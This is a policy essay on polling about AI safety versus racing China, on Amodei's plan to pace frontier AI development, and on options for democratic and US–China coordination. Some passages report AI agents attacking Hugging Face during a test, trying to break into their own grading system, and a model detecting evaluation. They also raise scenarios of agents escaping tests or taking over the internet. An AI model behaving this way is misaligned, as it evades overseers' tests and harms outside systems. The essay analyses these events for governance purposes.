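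| Poll | Choice for safety | Choice for speed or lighter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research, 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk rises | 62% to 20% |
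| Fox News | A careful approach, to manage risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Napolitan News Service | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might let countries like China lead are the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |
| Politico, MAGA Trump voters | Safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster | AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 42% to 42% |

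Gallup's question slightly favours safety, because it offers to "maintain" rules and many people prefer the status quo. Mentioning China doesn't by itself seem to reduce support for safety. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that about 80% favoured caution when a Fox News question named China, and 80% favoured protecting the public over promoting innovation when a different Fox question did not. But the Fox question about China mentioned no drawback to caution. Napolitan's question included a warning that strict rules might make the country lose its lead, and the margin was only 10 points, with 23% unsure. These polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

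Politico's question is the fairest of these because it includes a downside for each choice. Among Trump voters outside the MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, which is the best evidence that a large group of Americans would accept weaker safeguards to beat China. Even so, only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI altogether.

### Why the two sets of results agree

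RAND asked how much people value American leadership in AI, while Change Research asked what they would give up for it. A person can rate leadership 9 out of 10 and safety 10 out of 10, then choose safety when forced to pick one.

Many people want both safety rules and an American lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have given both answers (80 + 79 − 100). In Change Research's 2025 survey, 62% wanted strict rules and 65% thought it was worth trying to preserve the lead over China, so at least 27% must have given both answers. The share who thought the lead was worth trying to preserve was 53% among Democrats, 61% among independents and 80% among Republicans.

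CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same combination of views in a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted AI to slow down, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These views can be compatible, because a country with a lead of several months can slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

Forced-choice questions hide this possibility because they make people assume that safety rules endanger the US lead, although laws such as California's SB 53 probably shorten it by only a few days. The questions also don't specify how much of the lead would be lost. A voter who would accept a one-month delay might refuse to let China lead permanently, and "potentially ceding" the lead could mean either.

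Americans also disagree about whether the United States is ahead. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were equal, and 33% were unsure. Someone who believes China is already ahead may think the country has very little to lose from strict rules, or may think it must avoid any further delay. The polls do not show which view is more common.

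### How sponsors shape the answers

A poll's sponsor can influence the result by choosing which answers to offer. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters for ARI (2026), a group that favours AI regulation, 50% wanted safety reviews like those for new medicines, 41% wanted the government to approve AI systems before release, and 9% chose "neither", the only other option. The poll did not offer voluntary standards as an answer, so it does not show that 91% of Republicans want compulsory review.

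Industry groups do this too. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology trade association TechNet, asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" and 50 states "mandating their own". With no option to be unsure, 71% chose the national policy. But when the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters what states should be allowed to do, only 16% wanted to bar them from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

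Both results may be accurate, since a voter can want one national law and still want state laws until it exists. But a lobbyist for preemption could quote the first poll and an opponent the second.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, but it tested how much its wording affected the results. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Because most respondents supported oversight in every version, voters do seem to favor it, though the size of the majority is uncertain. The wording of the institute's June 2024 poll, which TIME published, was more one-sided. It described a careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the country. Three-quarters of each party preferred this to racing to build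 extremely powerful AI first, but respondents who mainly feared China also had good reason to choose it.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

The best way to find out is to give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, first told all their American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

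- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then judged two statements. One called for more investment in military AI even if that worsened the arms race. The other called for cooperation with China, such as common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other.

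Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The reason is unclear, because the article quoting Hawking also warned of catastrophic war and had no such effect. The nationalist article didn't increase support for investment, which is some evidence that appeals to the race persuade few people. But even participants who read no article had just heard that a race was under way, so the experiment can't show what happens when people first hear about one. It also concerned military spending rather than safeguards on companies.

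A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found a much larger effect. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% but remained higher than support for fast development, which rose from 19% to 33%. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without the prompt, so some people may have changed their answer because the second question hinted that they should. Still, the poll suggests that support for safeguards can weaken when people think about China.

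TechNet also asked its poll's main question twice, with a dozen questions in between. Most of these presented arguments for a single national policy, several of them about China or national security. Support rose only from 71% to 75%. However, voters had answered questions about China before they first gave their view, so the first figure may already include much of the effect of mentioning China.

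Lee, Larsen and Wu ran the clearest newer experiment, described in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*. They randomly reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those users became more willing to share personal data with private companies. This is close to what critics of race framing fear, but it doesn't show that the users would support weaker privacy laws or that Americans would react the same way.

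### Other countries, and people nearer to power

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied the trade-off indirectly. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. The proposals also varied in whether governments or companies would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international. Changing several features at once made it harder for people to guess which answer the researchers wanted.

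People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. But in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which hides part of the preference. If *q* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × q = 56%, so q ≈ 60%

A 60–40 preference is clear but much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Part of the difference comes from the mix of countries, since the preference was among the strongest in the United States and weaker in India. The experiment also measured how people weigh safety against innovation, not against falling behind a rival, which the proposals did not mention.

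People in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. Still, Chinese respondents supported regulation as strongly as people in Britain and the United States. The Jamestown Foundation published an earlier survey in which 85.3% of elite Chinese students agreed that the government should regulate AI, close to the 82% of American adults who agreed in a 2022 poll. Neither group had to weigh regulation against another goal, and the Chinese students may have been thinking of state control of content.

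Surveys of the public don't measure what officials would choose, and the nearest substitute is Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of social groups. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than other respondents. If officials resemble this group, they may be more willing than most voters to give up some safety for innovation, but few people in this group make policy.

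*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that people who think a weapon is dangerous don't want to face an enemy who has it.

### Why policy has not followed

Voters want AI rules but disagree about who should make them. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A politician who blocks a bill can therefore still claim to support safety. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so neither party can count on the issue to win votes, even though 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

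Trump also depends most on the voters who are least willing to put safety first. His core supporters split 42–42, so he risks less by weakening safeguards than the national figures suggest. Companies lobby on specific clauses that most voters never hear about, and the race argument is more persuasive in Washington than with the public. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that there you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

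## Can democracies regulate together while China goes its own way?

A country that adopts a strict AI rule alone bears the whole burden, while every other country shares the benefit if the rule prevents a disaster. Its officials may also fear that its firms will lose business to foreign ones. If several countries adopt the rule together, they have less reason to fear losing business to each other, but they may still fear losing it to a country that stays out.

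Suppose four countries are considering a safety rule. Each country that adopts it loses 3 and gives all four a benefit of 2, because a safer model in one country also protects the others. A country that acted alone would get 2 − 3 = −1, so it does nothing. If all four act, each gets 8 − 3 = 5. If one refuses, it gets 6, and the other three still get 6 − 3 = 3 each, more than the 0 they would get if no country acted. Going ahead leaves the three worse off only if the fourth can use its advantage to harm each of them by more than 3. Much of the dispute over regulating without China is about how large that harm would be.

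The three also have to hold each other to the rule. A member that quits still gets 4 from the other two and gives up nothing, so it gains 1 by leaving. A penalty larger than 1, such as losing access to the others' markets, would keep it in.

Companies face the same problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that whenever one company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But it released Astra even though the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers had told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe.

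### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive proposes the best-known plan for slowing down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents also tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' safeguards for the test. These objections weaken the forecast, but the agents did attack Hugging Face without being asked to.

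Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. Training would continue. The plan has three parts, which don't have to happen in strict order.

Each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access like an employee's. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same.

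Amodei also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He would prefer a law covering every American frontier company, because it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. But he expects legislation to be slow, so he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

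The last part is an attempt to reach an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for one, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei calls a global pause "unlikely".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the domestic half of the plan into an outline for legislation. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A model much stronger than its predecessors would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one, so that evaluators had a chance to find a hidden fault before the model could pass it on.

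Some of this was already Anthropic's policy. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that governments require testing, outside evaluators and regular disclosure. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the government could block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The limits on speed are the most important addition and the part that other companies have done least to adopt. The accord those companies signed at the White House in September includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of each company's board. It also leaves open the possibility of making these steps law, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could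 pass an audit while meeting very different standards.

"Coordination among democracies" is a somewhat misleading phrase, because one democracy, the United States, has most of the frontier companies. It also holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and about 5% for the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If Congress passed Amodei's five principles, they would cover most of what he wants to slow down, whatever France or Japan did. Allies can't replace an American rule, but their help would make one harder to escape, because the Netherlands controls the machines that print advanced chips, Britain has some of the best government testers, and Europe is a market that no large developer wants to lose.

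### Where the plan came from

Amodei set out an earlier version, which he called an "entente" strategy, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only for a time, by securing its supply of chips, scaling up quickly and denying chips to its adversaries. It would use the lead to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

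Amodei has kept the chip controls in every version since. In January 2026 he argued that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during the critical years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In June he returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* summarises the coalition's purpose as coordinating AI development, access to chips, export controls, safety standards and defensive uses of AI.

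In 2024 the coalition was supposed to scale quickly and bargain from strength. That plan changed in September, and the coalition would now give up part of its lead for safety. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting the democracies' lead to be as large as possible, to give them "the breathing room we need" to slow down.

Slowing down and widening the lead are arithmetically compatible aims for the United States, though The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking for both. If better security and chip controls add four months to the lead and a compulsory wait takes away two and a half, the lead still grows by a month and a half. The harder question is how China responds to the controls. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The New Indian Express argues that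 Amodei's essay assumes this outcome, and that in the model it ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its supply of chips falls. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about incidents with Beijing.

That is a good criticism of the essay's balance but a less persuasive argument against chip controls, which are dangerous mainly when the rival can still catch up, as China can now.

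### The European route

Rules can also spread without any agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad because of the size of the European market. A company that has to change its product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere. It may then want its own government to impose the same rule on competitors at home, since it has already paid to comply. Other governments may also copy a European law simply because it is ready to use.

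One clear advantage of this route over a democratic coalition is that it applies to anyone who sells in Europe. A Chinese company has to comply on the same terms as an American one, and nobody has to negotiate with Beijing.

The effect's reach depends on whether a company can split its product by region. A developer can easily switch off a feature for European users, as Meta and Apple have done, but it can't easily train a separate model for Europe, because training costs so much. Rules about how a company trains and tests a model should therefore spread further than rules about what an app may do. There is some sign of this in OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, in which it asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI wanted to avoid extra duties, but it was proposing a European document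 as the common standard.

Other governments have copied the AI Act much less than they copied the GDPR. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does on high-risk ones. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while a company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when Parliament closed its session. The EU has also given other governments a reason to wait by postponing its own high-risk duties.

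The more basic limit is that the AI Act mainly governs what companies put on the European market. It exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, so it would largely not apply to a company that used its strongest model only to build the next one. European market rules can therefore spread testing, documentation and incident reporting, but they can't impose Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait on a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

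### Do allies' rules help China?

ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, objects that allies who regulate American technology companies help China by weakening the firms that compete with it. On this view, joint regulation by democracies would be worse than none, because it would mostly burden China's competitors.

The objection is weak where a rule binds every seller equally, but stronger for models that people download. An American company with offices and customers in Europe has a lot to lose from a fine, whereas a Chinese developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue. The AI Act also exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Since many Chinese companies release their best models openly and most leading American ones don't, a law that applies the same rules to everyone can still burden American companies more.

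European regulators could reduce this difference by putting duties on the businesses that use a model. A bank that downloads DeepSeek's model would then have to meet the same standard as one that rents OpenAI's. That would shift costs onto European firms, many of them small. ITIF's objection is therefore a reason to design allied rules that account for open models. It doesn't apply to the kind of rule Amodei wants, which the United States would adopt for its own companies and its allies would then copy.

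### Would the rules protect Anthropic?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was seeking rules that would benefit itself. Several writers had already made the charge in more detail. Il Foglio describes the plan as a cartel of today's largest companies, all of them American. Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks the state to impose them on its rivals, which the newspaper calls a classic way of raising rivals' costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the burden would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

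The best evidence for the charge is the cost of evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. That $200 million a year would be 40% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which New York's heaviest duties begin. This is an extreme case, because a smaller developer would need far fewer evaluators than Anthropic does, but a law that required the same arrangement regardless of size would keep new competitors out.

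The compulsory wait is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply when a company had a model much stronger than earlier ones, so it would bind the leader first and give others time to catch up. A general limit on the rate of progress could instead keep the companies in their present order. Legislators who worry about regulatory capture should therefore be more willing to accept a compulsory wait than a general limit.

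Evaluators' independence is a more serious problem than their cost. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to upset it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic's June framework offered a partial solution. According to The Decoder, it proposed that evaluators have no financial ties to the developers they assess, and that a system of ratings and assignments prevent companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. A government could go further by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy that rises with each developer's revenue, which would also answer most of the objection about cost.

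Evaluators are already having trouble getting full access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but reports that, to protect trade secrets, they have not given the full employee-like access they promised. Zvi also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. If a company that supports regulation does this, a hostile one could surely meet the formal requirements of a reporting law without changing what it does.

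Sacks has a different remedy, product liability, which lets people sue a company for the harm its product causes. It needs no new agency and gives large companies no special role. Zvi quotes Amodei as wanting regulation on top of full liability, and as opposing any federal law that stops states from going further in most areas. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. Liability alone does little to discourage the largest risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

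### When companies agree among themselves

Until Congress acts, the companies would have to coordinate voluntarily, and that may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back better models could look much like an agreement by three oil companies to pump less oil. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. The New Indian Express describes what he wants as an antitrust waiver.

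*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop a product can easily go on to discuss prices and customers. But much useful cooperation carries little risk of this. If one company discovers that its agents can escape from a common kind of test environment, it can tell the others without agreeing to delay a product or raise prices. The accord already commits the companies to regular meetings on standards, and the president's signature does not change antitrust law.

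An agreement on speed is the difficult case. The simplest solution is for the government to set the limit, so that companies obey a regulator and don't need to make promises to each other. This is another reason to treat voluntary pacing as a stopgap and to give any waiver an end date and a narrow scope.

### What Trump rejects

Trump opposes both the slowdown and shared control. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was at least a year ahead.

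The strongest part of this position is that sharing technical work with a rival can give away an advantage, but little in Amodei's plan depends on such sharing. Evaluators inside American companies would report to Americans, and a wait imposed by Congress would involve no foreign body.

Trump's own estimate of a 12-month lead also undermines his case against waiting. The United States could impose four delays of two and a half months each and still be two months ahead, even if China didn't slow down. Outside estimates of the lead are shorter, and anyone who trusts them has a better reason than Trump does to resist repeated delays.

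### Does China have to be included?

Critics also object that Amodei's plan overlooks the rules China already has. A coalition that ignores those rules may miss a chance to cooperate, because two governments that both require tests before release could compare methods without either conceding anything. But China's binding tests mostly concern content and don't cover the internal research that Amodei most wants to slow down.

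Whether China has to join depends on which danger the rules are meant to prevent. American rules alone can stop an American company from losing control of its own model, but they can prevent misuse only until an equally capable Chinese model is free to download. Keeping AI systems from improving themselves beyond human control will eventually require China's participation, though a country well behind the frontier will face that danger later.

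Chinese state media have rejected the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, which called it an attempt to preserve American dominance through technological barriers and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The wording is propaganda, but the objection behind it is serious. A country that is behind has little reason to sign rules that keep it behind, especially if the other side plans to keep denying it chips.

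Which country a limit favours depends on its form. Suppose American models stand at 100 on some scale of ability and Chinese ones at 80. If both countries agree to advance by no more than 10 a year, the gap stays at 20 for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree instead that nobody may go beyond 120 until certain safety problems are solved, then at the same pace the United States reaches the ceiling after two years and China catches up after four. China should therefore prefer a ceiling and the United States a speed limit, so one side would probably have to offer the other something in return for a deal. This could be access to American safety research or to AI services in medicine, similar to the bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled.

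In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give developing countries more of a say. China would have more influence there than in a club of rich democracies. The organization would also suit many countries that have no frontier AI companies and want affordable AI. McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that poorer countries will not divide into two economic camps, and will ignore American lectures about communism if China offers cheaper models. He favours cutting only the ties with China that threaten security.

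In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate now that Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against shared threats. As the writer admits, the study was about the public and not about leaders, who often negotiate with governments they have insulted. The chip controls are probably a bigger obstacle to cooperation than Amodei's language.

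### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two countries agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI.

At the Washington summit of September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled the next exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The governments' accounts differ even on what to call the subject. According to the American account, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), both leaders adopted Trump's term, "super intelligence",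 while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

None of this slows AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, talked about keeping AI under human control. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both sides to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Amodei welcomed the incident channel, a small part of what he had asked for.

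The channel could still be useful. If a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke out of an American company's test and got into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might well assume that the US government had ordered it. A call within the hour could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had noticed the escape and told its own government. An incident channel between countries therefore depends on incident reporting at home, which evaluators and laws such as SB 53 can improve.

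### Agreements that need little trust

The promise about nuclear weapons needs almost no inspection, because no president or general secretary wants to lose the decision to start a nuclear war. Each country would also have its own reason to keep an agreement not to help anyone build biological weapons with AI, since an epidemic would cross borders. That agreement would be fairly easy to check, because testers in either country could download or rent the other's public models and see whether they refuse to help.

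Limits on the speed of research are at the other extreme. Amodei's model for them is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. It suggests a better guide is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but not underground, where they could not.

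The comparison is a strong argument against starting with a speed limit, though perhaps not against ever having one. Later arms treaties let inspectors visit missile bases, and governments could in principle let inspectors into data centres or fit chips with devices that record how they are used. Neither country has agreed to anything of the kind. Inspectors would also need to know what they were measuring, and in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Domestic regulation has the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposals describe the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

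| Route | What somebody has to check | Who can enforce it | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pacing by companies | Training and internal use of models, from inside each company | Each company's board, and public pressure | A company can restrict access or drop its promise |
| Common laws among democracies | The same things, by the same standard in each country | National regulators and courts | Congress has passed no such law, and there are no agreed tests |
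| EU rules that spread through the market | Products and documents when a company sells in Europe | The EU, through fines or a ban on sales | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Narrow US–China agreements | Very little, or only the behaviour of public models | Nobody, but each side has its own reasons to comply | They cover few dangers |
| A US–China limit on speed | How each country uses its data centres | Nobody, unless both accept inspectors | Outsiders cannot tell training from ordinary use |

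### Would a democratic bloc slow the race or harden it?

A bloc of democracies would make its own companies more careful and also try to keep China behind in AI, and these two goals are in tension.

Making American companies more careful should slow the AI race. The leading American companies are each other's closest rivals, so a rule that binds all of them removes much of the pressure to cut corners, even if no Chinese company changes anything. Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models. Placing evaluators in American companies' offices would also not threaten the Chinese government.

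Keeping China behind is more likely to intensify the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if Americans gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Chinese leaders could reasonably see a plan for military superiority as a threat and respond with more spending and secrecy, as the security dilemma predicts. Bauschard also argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in one kind of model doesn't by itself bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies.

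Amodei would reply that the two halves depend on each other, because democracies can safely wait only while they are ahead. That is true of long or repeated waits, but evaluators, testing and incident reports shorten the lead by days rather than months. Democracies could adopt those without any new measure against China, and debate chips separately.

The bloc's members would also need to trust one another, which has become harder. Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* points out that American officials have long relied on export controls and executive agreements rather than treaties, which leaves them wide discretion. Anthropic supported that approach when the target was China, then became a target itself in June 2026. After that episode, European governments have less reason to tie their rules to Washington's. The Korea Times suggests that countries without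 frontier companies pool their resources, which would at least give them something to bargain with.

A bloc is less likely to intensify the race if it says in advance how China could join. The 2024 version of the entente offered China a bargain, but only if it gave up competing, which no Chinese leader is likely to accept. A smaller offer would be more credible. For example, the democracies could publish the tests they require for dangerous abilities, recognise the results of Chinese laboratories that let outsiders repeat those tests, and share reports of serious incidents with any government that does the same. Tencent and DeepSeek have already invited outside evaluators to test their models, so Chinese companies might be the first to qualify.
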